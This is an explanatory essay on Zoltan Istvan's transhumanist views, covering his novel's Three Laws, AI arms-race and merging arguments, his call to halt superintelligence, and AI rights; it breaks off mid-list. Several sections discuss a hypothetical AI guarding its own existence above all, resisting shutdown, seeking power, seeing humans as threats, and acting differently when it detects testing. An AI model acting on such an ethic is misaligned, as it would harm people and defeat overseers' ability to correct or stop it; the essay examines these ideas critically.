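# Zoltan Istvan on AI risk, AI rights and transhumanist politics

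## Who Istvan is and what The Transhumanist Wager argues

Zoltan Istvan (born 1973) is an American writer and political candidate who campaigns for transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. He earned a degree in philosophy and religion at Columbia University, then reported for the National Geographic Channel, covering the war in Kashmir among other subjects. On assignment in Vietnam he narrowly escaped a landmine, and afterwards he devoted his career to promoting science as a way to defeat death.

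Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* came out in 2013. He then wrote for the Huffington Post, Slate and the New York Times. In 2014 he founded the Transhumanist Party and announced a run for the White House, according to Scientific American's *Turned Off by Trump and Clinton? Vote for a Transhumanist for President*. He ran three more campaigns, each under a different party label, and later took a master's degree in practical ethics at Oxford.

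Transhumanists disagree about what transhumanism includes. Benedikter, Siepmann and McIntosh compare two standard accounts in *Zoltan Istvan's "Teleological Egocentric Functionalism"*. The philosopher Max More stresses the uninhibited use of technology to lengthen lives, sharpen minds and improve bodies. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, counts the study of the technology's "potential dangers" as part of transhumanism.

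Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human understanding. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* summarises the usual view, in which AGI is a brief stage before superintelligence. Istvan holds a version of this view. In an essay carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, he calls the arrival of an AI at or above human level "AI Day" and predicts that it will displace Christmas as the most important day in the world.

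### The novel

Jethro Knights, the hero of *The Transhumanist Wager*, steps on a defective mine, survives, and resolves to conquer death. Giulio Prisco's *The Transhumanist Wager and the terrifying struggle for the future* gives the fullest outline of what follows. Knights sails alone around the world in a boat he built, working as a journalist. In Kashmir he falls in love with Zoe Bach, a physician drawn to Eastern mysticism. He returns to an America in deep recession, where the Reverend Belinas leads a violent religious movement against transhumanists and the government goes along with it. Belinas's men behead a scientist who works on mind uploading, the transfer of a mind into a computer. The transhumanists' leader, the gentle Preston Langmore, cannot protect them, and Knights takes over.

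The novel's protagonist, Jethro Knights, founds Transhumania, a floating state of scientists and engineers, which defeats the world's combined navies. He then destroys the Vatican, the Kaaba, the Wailing Wall and the Forbidden City with missiles and sets up a world government under his own rule, with science education for all, compulsory schooling and limits on who may have children.

### The wager

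Without the plot, and in Istvan's own summary of it, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reasoning person who loves life wants to live as long as possible, and so wants to be immortal.
2. Nobody can know whether they will go on existing after death.
3. Doing nothing does not help the odds, since everyone seems bound to die and may then cease to exist.
4. Scientific work against death might help the odds.
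5. So the logical course is to do something scientifically constructive about death beforehand.

Knights states the conclusion more harshly, saying that whoever loves life will safeguard, extend and improve it, and that any other choice is "a betrayal of that life".

The title recalls Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that the chance of an infinitely happy life made belief in God a good bet. The futurist David Wood compares the two wagers in *A muscular new kid on the block* (2013), a post on his blog, dw2. He repeats the classic objection to Pascal that there are many possible gods, they seem to want different things, and the bet alone cannot tell anyone which to serve. Istvan's version partly avoids this objection, because research produces evidence and a bettor can compare one line of research with another. But Istvan grants that nobody knows what follows death, so a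 believer who thinks her conduct affects her afterlife still has no reason to give up Pascal's bet.

Suppose a person's own efforts raise their chance of an indefinitely long life by *p*, that such a life is worth *V* to them, and that the efforts require a sacrifice worth *C*. The wager is worth making when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. If *V* is infinite, even the smallest chance justifies any sacrifice, which is why people distrust Pascal's reasoning. If *V* is merely very large, the answer depends on *p*, which is probably tiny for anyone who is not a biologist or a billionaire. A donation or a vote might still be worthwhile, but reorganising one's whole life around the project is much harder to justify.

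The talk of betrayal goes further still and has less support. A person can want ten more years, and ten more after those, without wanting an endless life. People who love life also mostly love things in it, such as their children or their work, and these compete with longevity research for their time. A desire gives someone a reason to act, but other reasons can outweigh it. To turn the desire into a duty, Istvan would need to show that people owe it to their own lives to prolong them, and he does not argue for this. Langmore, in the novel, does not rely on this premise. He is happy to think that his grandchildren may be immortal.

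Even a reader who accepts every step of the argument might not reach Knights's conclusion, because clean water has a better record of extending life than grander medicine does. The blogger Rick Searle, one of the novel's harshest critics, notes that mundane public health measures nearly doubled human lifespans, and complains that Istvan disdains them as a rival to grander medicine.

### Teleological Egocentric Functionalism and the Three Laws

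Knights builds the wager into a philosophy that Istvan calls Teleological Egocentric Functionalism (TEF). It is teleological because it has a goal, or *telos*, which is to become an "omnipotender", someone who contends for as much power as he can get and whose first task is to escape his biological limits. It is egocentric because a transhumanist, on this view, "has no immediate concern for others". It is functionalist because people matter for what they contribute to the goal.

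TEF leaves room for love and friendship. Benedikter and colleagues explain that the would-be omnipotender still depends on other people's knowledge and inspiration, and can be happy in their company. But a person who no longer offers these things, or who obstructs transhuman development, loses his place in the society. They also point out that Istvan never precisely defines "reasonable", the standard for everything else in TEF. In practice, Knights decides what counts as reasonable.

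Micah Redding (2014), in *Relational Transhumanism*, gives the text of the Three Laws of Transhumanism, which condense the philosophy:

1. A transhumanist must safeguard their own existence "above all else".
2. A transhumanist must pursue omnipotence by the quickest route that the First Law allows.
3. A transhumanist must protect "value in the universe", but only where the first two laws leave room for it.

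Istvan's laws resemble Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in form, but their order is nearly the reverse. Asimov's robots must protect humans first and themselves last. Istvan's laws cover other people only if they count as "value in the universe", which comes third.

This ranking, not the wager, permits Knights to override everyone else. If the wager gives Knights a reason to protect his life, it gives his neighbour the same reason to protect hers, and it doesn't make his life more important than hers. He needs the First Law to get from "I want to live" to "I may kill you if you are in my way". He accepts this consequence, and tells Belinas that he would kill his wife "a thousand times over" to reach his goals.

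Several reviewers who share Istvan's hopes for life extension objected to the extent of Knights's violence. Prisco, who calls himself a radical transhumanist, could accept violence in self-defence, but not a hero who regards other people as expendable and would not stop at mass murder. Gennady Stolyarov, in a review for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), sided with Knights for most of the book, until the counter-attack began. By then Transhumania had the means to strike only those who had attacked it. Stolyarov saw clear parallels with Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, but thought they ended when Knights sets out to conquer the world. Rand's heroes withdraw from a society that exploits them and let it fall apart rather than conquer it. Her ethics of rational self-interest forbids sacrificing others to oneself as firmly as it forbids sacrificing oneself to others.

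Searle was far more hostile. In *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, on Utopia or Dystopia, he found elements of both Rand and Bolshevism in the novel. In a separate review there, he called its philosophy fascistic because it rates people as one would rate phones and discards the ones that underperform. He attributed Knights's cruelty to impatience, since Knights must overthrow the world now or die. He also raised a practical objection, awkward for anyone who takes the First Law seriously, that the book makes enemies for longevity research by threatening nearly every community on earth, and so has probably shortened his readers' lives.

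The best defence comes from Chris Armstrong (2013), in *Book Review*, who loves the novel and reads it as a cautionary tale. He argues that governments in the story imprison and kill transhumanists, so Knights's conduct under attack doesn't show how transhumanists would behave in ordinary times. This adequately explains the defence of Transhumania, but not the doctrine, which Knights holds long before the war. By page 12 he looks people in the eye and fails to see "anything of utility" in them, and an essay on page 53 already recommends "whatever means necessary".

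### How far Istvan agrees with his hero

Istvan has not treated TEF as a villain's creed. In a 2015 Goodreads comment, he said the novel presents "an original philosophy" that he had thought about for almost 20 years. In 2014 he published the Three Laws under his own name, as an ethics for real transhumanists. In a 2013 interview, Singularity Weblog's *The Transhumanist Wager Is A Choice We'll All Have To Make*, he said that "morality is often defined by the amount of time we have left", which is very close to the impatience Searle identified in Knights.

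Istvan's answers to critics have been milder than the book. He told Prisco that he wanted an artistic statement exciting enough to pull young people away from fantasy and towards careers in science. In October 2013, Wood chaired an online debate about the novel with Istvan, Prisco, Searle and Armstrong. In a later passage that Benedikter and colleagues quote, Istvan says that transhumanists only want a choice about when they die, that they can work with religious groups, and that "we can find the middle ground". That position is one Langmore could have taken, and Knights would have despised it. So the fairest reading is probably that Istvan endorses the wager and the laws but not the missiles. But the laws, taken literally, permit the missiles whenever using them is the quickest way to power and puts the transhumanist himself at no risk.

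### What the ethic implies about AI

In *The Transhumanist Wager*, AI is a useful technology and Knights's model for how to think, not an enemy. His engineers build robot weapons that run on AI, and he hopes to live on in a computer himself. According to the essay on page 53, transhumanists should act with the "cold clarity" of a super-intelligent machine, which they will become anyway. In *Jethro Knights—Human to Machine*, Armstrong (2019) interprets Knights as a man who behaves like a highly evolved machine intelligence, with the morality that an AI would likely adopt.

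Istvan took up that last idea outside fiction in a 2014 Huffington Post essay, *The Three Laws of Transhumanism and Artificial Intelligence*, which Pearltrees excerpts. The essay grew out of a talk in Oakland, California, on why an AI's morality will differ from human morality. Istvan wrote that he did not think programmers could build human values into a machine, "at least not over the long run." According to Redding, he expected an AI to embrace the Three Laws instead.

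If the laws applied to a superintelligence instead of a transhumanist, it would have to protect its own existence above all else, including from people who wanted to switch it off. It would also have to gain power as fast as it safely could. After that, it would be free to look after whatever it considered valuable. It would treat humans as Knights treats the rest of the world, and they could expect good treatment for as long as they were useful.

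Bostrom arrives at a similar danger through a different argument. In *Danger Ahead With AI*, Yorick Wilks (2019) sets out its steps, including "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any intelligent agent will pursue self-preservation and resources because these help it achieve its other goals. Istvan's laws make survival and power ends in themselves rather than means, so a machine that followed them would not accept its own shutdown for any better purpose.

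But another step in Bostrom's argument, "orthogonality", counts against Istvan's prediction. It is the idea that a superintelligence's final goals may be quite unrelated to ours. If high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, it does not by itself lead to the Three Laws, and an AI might as easily care about something else. Istvan needs a reason to think that a clever machine would be fundamentally selfish, and he cannot get one from Knights, a character he made up.

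Redding has a different objection to the laws. He argues that life has always depended on cooperation, and that creatures that cut themselves off from others come to harm. Wilks similarly complains that Bostrom's superintelligence competes with its rivals and never cooperates, unlike anything evolution has produced. Both arguments have force among beings that need one another, but they are less reassuring about a machine that no longer needs people. Even according to TEF, an omnipotender stays on good terms with his friends because he needs them.

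The laws also put their followers in conflict with each other, since two beings cannot both be omnipotent. Knights wants a universal dictatorship but would settle for "a draw", which a human would have little means of forcing on a superintelligence. If Istvan was right about how such a machine would reason, his own First Law required him to treat it as a mortal threat and find a way to join it, stop it or give it a motive to spare him.

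## AI takeover: from merging with machines to halting superintelligence

At different times Istvan has recommended joining a superintelligence, stopping it and winning its favour. In 2015 he mainly feared the people who would own a superintelligence, but by 2026 he feared the superintelligence itself.

### The race to be first

In March 2015, during his run for president, Istvan set out an argument he called the "AI Imperative" in Motherboard's *A Global Arms Race to Create a Superintelligent AI is Looming*. It has three steps:

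1. Experts think that a superintelligent AI is possible, and with enough resources someone could build one in 10 to 20 years.
2. If people can control it, whoever launches the first one will probably always have the strongest, because they can use it to undermine every rival.
3. The government that controls it will therefore almost certainly become the most powerful in the world.

He considered four responses. He thought a worldwide ban, like the one on chemical weapons, would fail because AI's potential benefits are so great that someone would build it anyway, in secret if necessary. He also expected an international consortium to fail, because powerful countries do not share military power. A single world government appealed to him, but he doubted that countries could form one in time. The remaining option was a race, on which he expected the American military to spend trillions of dollars.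 He wanted AI "to belong exclusively to America", though he hoped the country would share the nonmilitary benefits.

Istvan called the AI Imperative tautological, but it is not a tautology, because the argument fails if people cannot control the AI. Only a year earlier he had written that programmers could not keep human values in a machine over the long run. If he was right, the country that wins the race will simply be the first to face a superintelligence it cannot control. He also dismissed bans too quickly. Most countries did give up chemical weapons, although it helped that few people stood to make money from them, whereas many stand to make money from AI.

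A commenter in *Transhumanist Nationalism and AI Politics*, a discussion of the column on the forum LessWrong, doubted that AI added much to the danger, since large organisations could already carry out all the attacks Istvan feared. That is partly true, but a government with an obedient superintelligence would need far fewer people to go along with an attack than the thousands a large organisation needs, so fewer people could refuse or reveal it.

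In another Motherboard column later that year, Istvan worried more about what the winner would do. He defined the singularity in his own way, as the point where a human mind vastly increases its intelligence by physically merging with technology. To reach it, people would need a superintelligence and a means of joining their minds to it. He thought people might be able to upload their minds in 15 to 20 years, but he expected one nation to own the superintelligence, and that nation could then decide who could merge with it.

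A country might let all its citizens merge with a superintelligence, or only the very rich, or only senior party officials. Istvan asked what Vladimir Putin would do with that power, since anyone connected to a superintelligence could probably rewrite nuclear codes and stop power plants. He also predicted a "Singularity Disparity", in which the first people to merge do whatever is necessary to keep others from gaining the same power, because this guarantees their own. He said this was how an omnipotender thinks, which is what Jethro Knights aspires to be in *The Transhumanist Wager*, and added that the leading omnipotender on earth was already alive.

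He gave no advice about any of this, and wrote that he was explaining how events would probably unfold without calling them good or bad. He hoped only that people who had merged would soon stop caring about the Earth, so that other nations could follow them in time. But he had no easy answer for anyone who stayed behind and found that someone in the singularity wanted to enslave them. This problem made him "frown upon the singularity idea", just as he frowned upon an omnipotent God.

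These two columns do not fit together well. In March Istvan wanted exclusive American ownership, but later in the year he imagined America reserving the singularity for Americans and called that kind of exclusivity "potentially morally dubious". Hoping that America will share does not solve the problem, because if the Singularity Disparity is real, the winners have strong reasons not to share.

### "Go full cyborg"

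Istvan made his fullest case for merging in April 2018, in Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman*. He was replying to an essay by Roland Benedikter about Sophia, a talking robot to which Saudi Arabia had given citizenship. Most of the reply concerns rights for such beings, but it also contains an argument about how people can survive them:

1. Machines and genetically altered creatures will surpass ordinary humans, certainly within his daughters' lifetimes and probably within his own.
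2. Giant corporations and very rich people will probably own the technology, which makes it more dangerous to everyone else's livelihood.
3. Bans will not help. Religious belief might lead America to hold back, but secular China would carry on.
4. So ordinary people must take the technology into their own bodies and insist that everybody gets it. "Go full cyborg," he wrote.

Two other contributors to the same debate thought Istvan was worrying far too early. Rachel Lomasky pointed out that the AI of the day could not apply what it had learned to a new kind of task, and that even children far surpassed it. Ryan Calo thought the questions a genuine AI might raise were at least a century away. Istvan's view has held up better than either of theirs. A single model now writes essays, programs computers and works on research mathematics, and Calo's estimate of at least a century looks much too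 long.

The argument is weaker on what people should do about it. If corporations own the machines, they will probably own the implants too. Someone who buys an implant to keep her job will then depend on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, while competing with machines that need no wages. In *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, the broadcaster Komando (2026) similarly complains that the men who already own people's feeds and AI now have plans for the inside of their heads. Istvan's remedy is to insist on transhumanist advantages for all humanity, but he does not explain how people who cannot stop the corporations could make them share.

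He also firmly opposed stopping science "in any way unless it is explicitly harming people". Superintelligence does not exist yet and so is not harming anyone, which means that to support a halt he would later have to accept the risk of harm as sufficient reason.

### Doubts about merging

Istvan had lost much of this confidence by the time he discussed merging in an essay for Newsweek, written while he was a graduate student at Oxford. After considering the alternatives, he proposed giving robots rights in the hope that a future superintelligence would be grateful. He thought stopping AI was unlikely to work, for the same reason people didn't stop building nuclear weapons. Governments want power and businesses want growth, and he believed they would not give these up just because philosophers foresee a threat. He also thought doing nothing was risky, since a superintelligence might resent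 the damage humans do to the environment.

Another option, which Istvan credited to Elon Musk, was for people to upload their minds into an early AI and guide it to be kind before it became too powerful. But he saw "no guarantee" that this would work, and thought it "might just make AI feel violated in the long run".

That last phrase assumes an AI with feelings, but Istvan's worry doesn't depend on them. An AI that put its own survival first, as he expected in 2014, would have good reason to resist people who got inside it to change its goals.

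In 2018 Istvan wanted merging to help people keep up with machines, but in this essay he wanted it to help them steer one. It is doubtful that merging would do either.

Suppose a person and an AI start out equally capable, and linking them adds their abilities together. If the AI's ability then doubles every year while the person's stays the same, the person contributes half of the total at the start and about a thousandth after ten years. By then, an AI with no human attached would be almost as capable as the pair, and would not have to wait for a slow partner. It could also copy itself, which a person with an implant cannot do. David Friedman, another of the Cato contributors, asked what would happen when a sentient AI copied itself ten thousand times. Istvan's own essay supports this objection, because its warning about laws applies equally to implants. He warned that laws written for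 Sophia would be nearly obsolete by the time she matched human intelligence, because she might be many times smarter a year later.

Uploading might avoid some of these limits, since a mind running on a computer could copy itself and run faster on better hardware. But to keep pace with a superintelligence, it would have to rewrite itself repeatedly. In 2015 Istvan expected uploaded people to do this and still recognise their own values and memories. His only reason was that they wouldn't go through with it otherwise, but wanting to keep their values and memories doesn't mean they would keep them.

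A person linked to an AI can steer it, but the AI can also steer the person, and the more capable of the two will probably have more influence. A person who cannot follow the AI's plan can approve or refuse it, but cannot check it. In 2026 Istvan told Shapira, in *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*, that once people had a connection to AI in their heads, "a lot of our own thoughts might be automated". It isn't clear that a person in that condition would be in control.

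Current implants are a long way from any of this. In the same interview, Istvan said that Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, was already getting people out of wheelchairs, and that downloading a book into the brain was probably 24 months away. Neuralink's implants let paralysed people operate a computer by thought, but they do not make anyone walk. They read signals from the brain, whereas downloading a book would require writing knowledge into it, which is a different and much harder problem.

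### Rogue programmers and the call for a halt

In a January 2025 Newsweek piece, quoted in OnTheIssues' *Zoltan Istvan on Technology*, Istvan warned that programmers would release autonomous AIs "into the wild" regardless of the law. Some would do it for fun, others for profit, and a few as terrorism, to damage the world economy.

He compared this with the many illegal things that already happen on the web. But a law can be worth having even if some people break it. A rule against releasing autonomous AIs would also apply to large companies, which a government can inspect much more easily than it can find an anonymous programmer.

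In another Newsweek essay later in 2025, Istvan called on governments to halt superintelligence. The essay drew on an exchange with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. This call is probably compatible with Istvan's January warning that the law cannot stop a programmer from releasing an AI, because releasing one takes only a computer and a copy of an existing model, while training a more powerful one takes enormous data centres that governments can see. A halt could therefore work for some time, though it would get harder to enforce as training became cheaper.

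Goertzel, who has helped to organise AGI as a research field since the 2000s, wants the opposite. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with Shapira, he argued for speeding up AGI and decentralising its development, and was optimistic that superintelligence would benefit humanity. He had already answered Nick Bostrom, who favoured heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps restricting it to a few government-approved researchers. In *Superintelligence*, a paper that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepted that the arguments for catastrophe had some logical basis, but complained that people who had shown a disaster to be possible often talked as if they had shown it to be likely.

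Decentralisation addresses Istvan's fears of 2015, because no single country can control access to the singularity if many groups have AGI. It doesn't address his later fears, since a superintelligence that nobody can control is no safer when an open-source community builds it. Decentralisation also makes a halt harder to arrange. Goertzel told Koetsier, in *Global Superintelligence Arms Race*, that AGI was probably only a couple of years away and that four groups were competing to build it: US government interests, large US technology companies, China, and open-source communities. Unlike the other three, most open-source communities have no leaders who could sign an agreement to halt.

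### A fifty per cent chance of disaster

Istvan gave his most detailed account of the danger in the interview with Shapira, released on Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates, on 13 February 2026. He put the chance that AI kills most human beings at 50% or more, and expected that if it happened, it would take less than a decade. He said he had been optimistic about AI for years until he studied at Oxford.

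His first reason for the figure was that nobody can know which way things will go. This is the mistake Goertzel complained about, since not knowing what is in a locked box doesn't make it 50% likely to contain a diamond. Istvan also listed three ways people might survive: AI might leave us behind as we leave an anthill, prove useful to us, or merge with us. If ignorance made every outcome equally likely, disaster would be one of four outcomes, with a probability of 25%.

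But he had better reasons than ignorance. Some months earlier he had attended a gathering of about 80 AI experts at a mansion in San Francisco. Everyone he spoke to expected superintelligence within three to five years, and at least four of them were building bunkers or buying islands. The host's theme was "Worthy Successor", so the guests were hardly a fair sample of the field. Still, those spending their own money on bunkers presumably believed what they said. Istvan was depressed for two weeks afterwards.

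His other reason was what he called predation. He thinks an AI will probably want resources, power and its own survival, will see humans as a threat to them, and will win because it is stronger. The claim about what an AI will want resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence. The claim that it will see humans as a threat borrows from animals, which evolved to compete for food and territory, and an AI has no such history. But an AI might harm humans without seeing them as a threat, just as people destroy anthills to build roads.

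Istvan compared creating a superintelligence to inviting aliens to Earth. He said nobody would invite aliens more powerful than us, however exciting it sounded. The comparison works well for the main point, that people should not put themselves at the mercy of something whose intentions they don't know. But it leaves out that engineers build and train an AI, so they have some influence over its goals. Istvan has less reason than most to be reassured by this, because he doubts that human values will last in a machine.

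He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Without giving a source, he said the risk of nuclear war was closer to 8 to 12%, because the two sides could always talk to each other, and nobody would have accepted a build-up with even odds of disaster. In the earlier Newsweek essay he had cited nuclear weapons as evidence that a halt was hopeless, but he now used them to argue that carrying on was unacceptable. Both points can be true, since people built the weapons despite the danger and then worked hard for decades to avoid using them.

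Istvan told the guests at the mansion that he wanted to live indefinitely, and that a 50% risk was too high for him. The Transhumanist Wager does not clearly support him. If an endless life is worth vastly more than an ordinary one, a person who expects to die of old age should accept a 50% risk of early death for a good chance of immortality. The gamble is foolish only for someone who expects to become immortal without a superintelligence, as Istvan does. He told Gulf News that biological immortality was possible within five to eight years. A transhumanist who finds this forecast far too optimistic, and cares only about her own survival, could use his wager to argue for building superintelligence as soon as possible.

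### Halting until people can merge

Istvan still supports merging with machines, but he now treats it as one of the conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence rather than as an alternative to a ban. In January 2026, Prakash's *Zoltan Istvan* (2026) presented an interview with him as a case for joining with machines, and the programme of Congreso Futuro (2026), a Chilean conference where he was due to speak, introduced him as someone who explores AI as a tool for human evolution. A few weeks later he told Shapira that nobody should create superintelligence until people can "fully merge with it or control it".

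His own forecasts help to explain the change. In 2015 he expected superintelligence between about 2025 and 2035 and uploading between about 2030 and 2035, so people might have been able to merge in time. In 2026 he put superintelligence three to eight years away, and chips that keep people constantly connected to AI 10 to 25 years away. By those figures, people would have to delay superintelligence by two to 22 years to merge first. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a delay of similar length. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can put it off until 2040 and use the time to prepare.

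Shapira asked whether Istvan would support an international treaty and hardware that gave its members a pause button. Istvan supported it "one hundred percent", but thought it unrealistic because so many world leaders are egotistical. Shapira replied that egotistical leaders have still avoided nuclear war, because they don't want to die. This is a fair reply, but a danger restrains leaders only if they believe in it, and that is easier with nuclear bombs than with superintelligence because everyone has seen what a nuclear bomb does.

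Istvan also said that America needs to win the AI race against China, but he wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Holding both positions requires a clear line between AI and superintelligence, which he does not draw. He says the AI he welcomes will be a better doctor than his wife and better than any physicist, and that within ten years it may leave only 1 or 2% of people with work. Such an AI would be more capable than humans in most fields, which is very close to the definition of superintelligence.

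If leaders will not agree to halt work on superintelligence, Istvan thinks a world government with "top-down authority" will probably have to make them. He would prefer to create that government by treaty, but thinks it will almost certainly not form peacefully. In 2015 he rejected world government because it would take too long, and he now expects superintelligence sooner than he did then. A government strong enough to stop every laboratory would also have the kind of power over other people that he objected to in 2015, and he has not explained who would keep it in check.

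## Two arguments for giving AI rights

In December 2015, Istvan asked the American government to give AIs rights, nine months after urging the country to build the first superintelligence and keep it for itself. He has since offered two reasons. One is justice, because a machine with a mind would deserve protection as much as a person does. The other is self-protection, because a superintelligence might treat people well if they had treated AIs well. Either reason could be good even if the other is bad, since a machine might suffer without being dangerous or be dangerous without feeling anything.

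### The Transhumanist Bill of Rights

On 14 December 2015 Istvan taped the one-page Transhumanist Bill of Rights to a wall of the US Capitol. In *Do cyborgs need their own legal rights?*, an essay for Quartz, Istvan (2019) recalls that police threatened to arrest him, but that the page soon fell off and the officers and journalists chuckled.

The original Bill has a preamble and six articles, three of which deal directly with AI:

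- Article 1 gives humans, "sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs, and other advanced sapient life forms" the right to end involuntary suffering, to improve themselves and to live indefinitely.
- Article 3 gives them all "morphological freedom", the right to do whatever they want with their bodies and their intelligence so long as it hurts nobody else.
- Article 4 commits them all to take every reasonable precaution against existential risks, such as plagues, asteroids and "rogue artificial intelligence".

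Istvan uses the term "advanced sapient life forms" for thinking beings other than ordinary humans. He wrote in Cato Unbound that he insists on the term because most people think only robots will need such rights. He expected gene editing to produce new kinds of intelligent creatures too, possibly within 15 years.

Article 4 makes AIs themselves responsible for guarding against dangerous AI, but Articles 1 and 3 make this harder. An AI that rewrites itself to become more intelligent is exercising its rights and hurts nobody in the process, but afterwards it may be too capable for anyone to stop. Engineers who became worried could not simply delete it, because it would have a right to an indefinite lifespan. Article 4 would have to override the other two, and the Bill has no rule about which article takes precedence.

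Members of the US Transhumanist Party later rewrote the Bill by proposing new articles and ranking competing wordings in electronic votes. This produced version 2.0 and then, in December 2018, version 3.0, which has 43 articles and also protects animals and plants enhanced to think.

### The argument from justice

Istvan hoped that the United Nations would eventually amend its Universal Declaration of Human Rights to include machine intelligences, cyborgs and "virtual persons". If it didn't do so soon, he wrote in 2018, this would show that people had learned little from the struggles over women's suffrage, LGBT issues and racism. The comparison implies an argument:

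1. People used to deny others rights because of their sex, race or sexuality, and these were bad reasons.
2. It is an equally bad reason that a being consists of silicon, or that someone built it.
3. So a machine that resembles humans in the ways that matter should have rights too.

It is hard to say which ways matter. The Bill requires an AI to be sentient, which usually means that it can feel things such as pain and pleasure. The Quartz essay asks whether machines will deserve protection once their intelligence equals ours. A program that can do algebra may feel nothing, though even a mouse can suffer. Sentience is much harder to test for than intelligence, but the argument from justice needs something like it, since it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a machine to which nothing matters.

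Scientists disagree about whether AI can be conscious. Horgan (2026), in *Should Killer Robots Have Rights?*, quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that some leading theories imply that people are about to create conscious AI, while others imply that nothing like current AI could ever be conscious. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, thinks it is already conscious. *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he told the Telegraph it is hypocritical to give such beings fewer rights than us. His evidence is that AI behaves differently when it is aware that someone is testing it, and he says that being aware and being conscious are "pretty much the same thing". But a burglar alarm is aware of a burglar in the sense that it detects him and responds. A model could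 detect a test in a similar but far more sophisticated way and still have no experiences.

Wesley J. Smith rejects Istvan's comparison with civil rights in a December 2025 National Review article, *Robots Should Not Have “Rights”*. Smith, who chairs the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, argues that the old exclusions were wrong because they treated inherent equals as unequal. If a robot is not our equal, denying it rights does not repeat that mistake.

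Smith is right that the comparison proves little by itself. People have wrongly denied rights before, but that doesn't show that they are doing so now. But many of those who denied women the vote were also sure that women were not their equals, so Smith needs a separate reason for his confidence about machines. He gave one in an older National Review piece, *Machines Always Things, Never “Persons”*, where he wrote that AI would only mimic sentience, and that people could damage it but not harm it, as with a toaster. He thought this would be true even of machines containing human cells, because they would never be "integrated biological beings". He assumes that only biological beings can feel, which theories of consciousness disagree about.

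In *AI Machines*, Smith also argues that if we accept machines as persons, we will stop seeing human value as intrinsic or unique. That may be a reason to use a legal term other than "person" for a machine with rights, but it would not justify hurting a machine that could suffer.

Some of Istvan's LGBTQ friends who sympathise with transhumanism raised a different objection, that a futurist bill of rights would distract from their own unfinished struggle. He agreed that discrimination against people deserves attention, but replied that technology would not slow down in the meantime. His answer was reasonable because his immediate request in the Quartz essay was only for a discussion in Congress and some preliminary legal documents, which would not take much away from anyone else's campaign.

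### Copies and votes

The other contributors to the Cato Unbound (2018) debate were unconvinced. Rachel Lomasky, a machine learning researcher, thought it was too early to make policy for robot citizens, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, took the same view in Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018).

The AI of 2026 has badly weakened this argument. David Friedman, an economist and law professor, objected at the time to Calo's forecast of at least a century. He pointed out that just before the program AlphaGo became the world's best Go player, experts had thought such a program was at least five to ten years away. Friedman didn't expect human-level AI within a decade or two, but he thought the necessary programming breakthrough could come next week, next century or never.

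Calo's other reason for changing the subject has held up better. Robots were already killing people on the road and from the air, and algorithms were making decisions about people's liberty. He thought that discussing the rights of imaginary machines took time away from these problems. Algorithms make more such decisions now than in 2018, but the machines whose rights are being discussed are also less hypothetical.

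Calo and Friedman both raised the problem of copying, which does not depend on any forecast. In Calo's version, the "Copy or Vote Paradox", an AI claims two rights that Americans have, to procreate and to vote. It procreates by copying itself instantly, and every copy then demands a vote. Friedman imagined an AI that rents ten thousand computers for two days just before an election, loads a copy of itself onto each and casts ten thousand votes. He asked whether it would be committing mass suicide or mass murder if it then had the computers shut down. Lomasky thought people would resist a large bloc of robot voters unless a political party expected to control the bloc, in which case the parties would race to build supporters.

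Copying has become a more serious objection since 2018 because AI companies now routinely run many copies of the same model at once. The "swarms of agents" that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came up in Hinton's interview.

The ability to copy AIs is a much stronger objection to giving them votes than to protecting them from cruelty. If ten thousand copies can all suffer, there is more reason to protect them than if there were only one. Istvan's original Bill does not mention voting, although his comparison with women's suffrage suggests it.

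The number of AIs could be a problem even if they couldn't vote. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses the possibility that the interests of near-future AI systems, individually or in total, could morally outweigh those of humans. Istvan writes as though AIs would join humans as equals. If every copy of an AI counted as much as a person, humans could quickly become a tiny minority of those whose interests count, and he does not say whether he would accept this.

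Someone would also have to decide which machines qualify. Lomasky suggested IQ tests, civil service exams or the Turing test, which a machine passes if people talking to it cannot tell it from a human. Current models do well on tests like these, yet few people conclude that the models should vote. Friedman had warned that the Turing test would become less useful as programmers got better at creating the illusion of a person.

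### The robot-rights wager

Istvan's second argument avoids these questions. In an essay for Newsweek, he described the usual positions: human-level robots should have full rights, machines can never have any, or some machines should have certain rights depending on their abilities and whether they can suffer. He then proposed a reason for giving robots rights that "has nothing to do with whether they deserve or need them".

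The essay was online by June 2024, about 18 months before Smith replied to it, and probably by October 2023. Istvan announced it in a Lifeboat Foundation blog post, *Why Giving Rights to Robots Might One Day Save Humans*, which has a lower serial number than the foundation's *Creating Sapient Technology and Cyborg Rights Should Happen Soon* (October 2023). He therefore proposed the wager well before he called for a halt to superintelligence in 2025.

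Like the Transhumanist Wager, this argument is based on Pascal's claim that any chance of an infinitely happy afterlife outweighs the worldly pleasures a believer gives up. Istvan replaces God with a superintelligence because it might be able to extend human lives indefinitely.

He also mentioned a related but darker idea, Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. People who fear the punishment would have a reason to start building the AI now.

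Istvan's own argument has five steps:

1. AI could become godlike this century. He cites a survey, which he does not name, in which 90% of AI experts expected the singularity by then.
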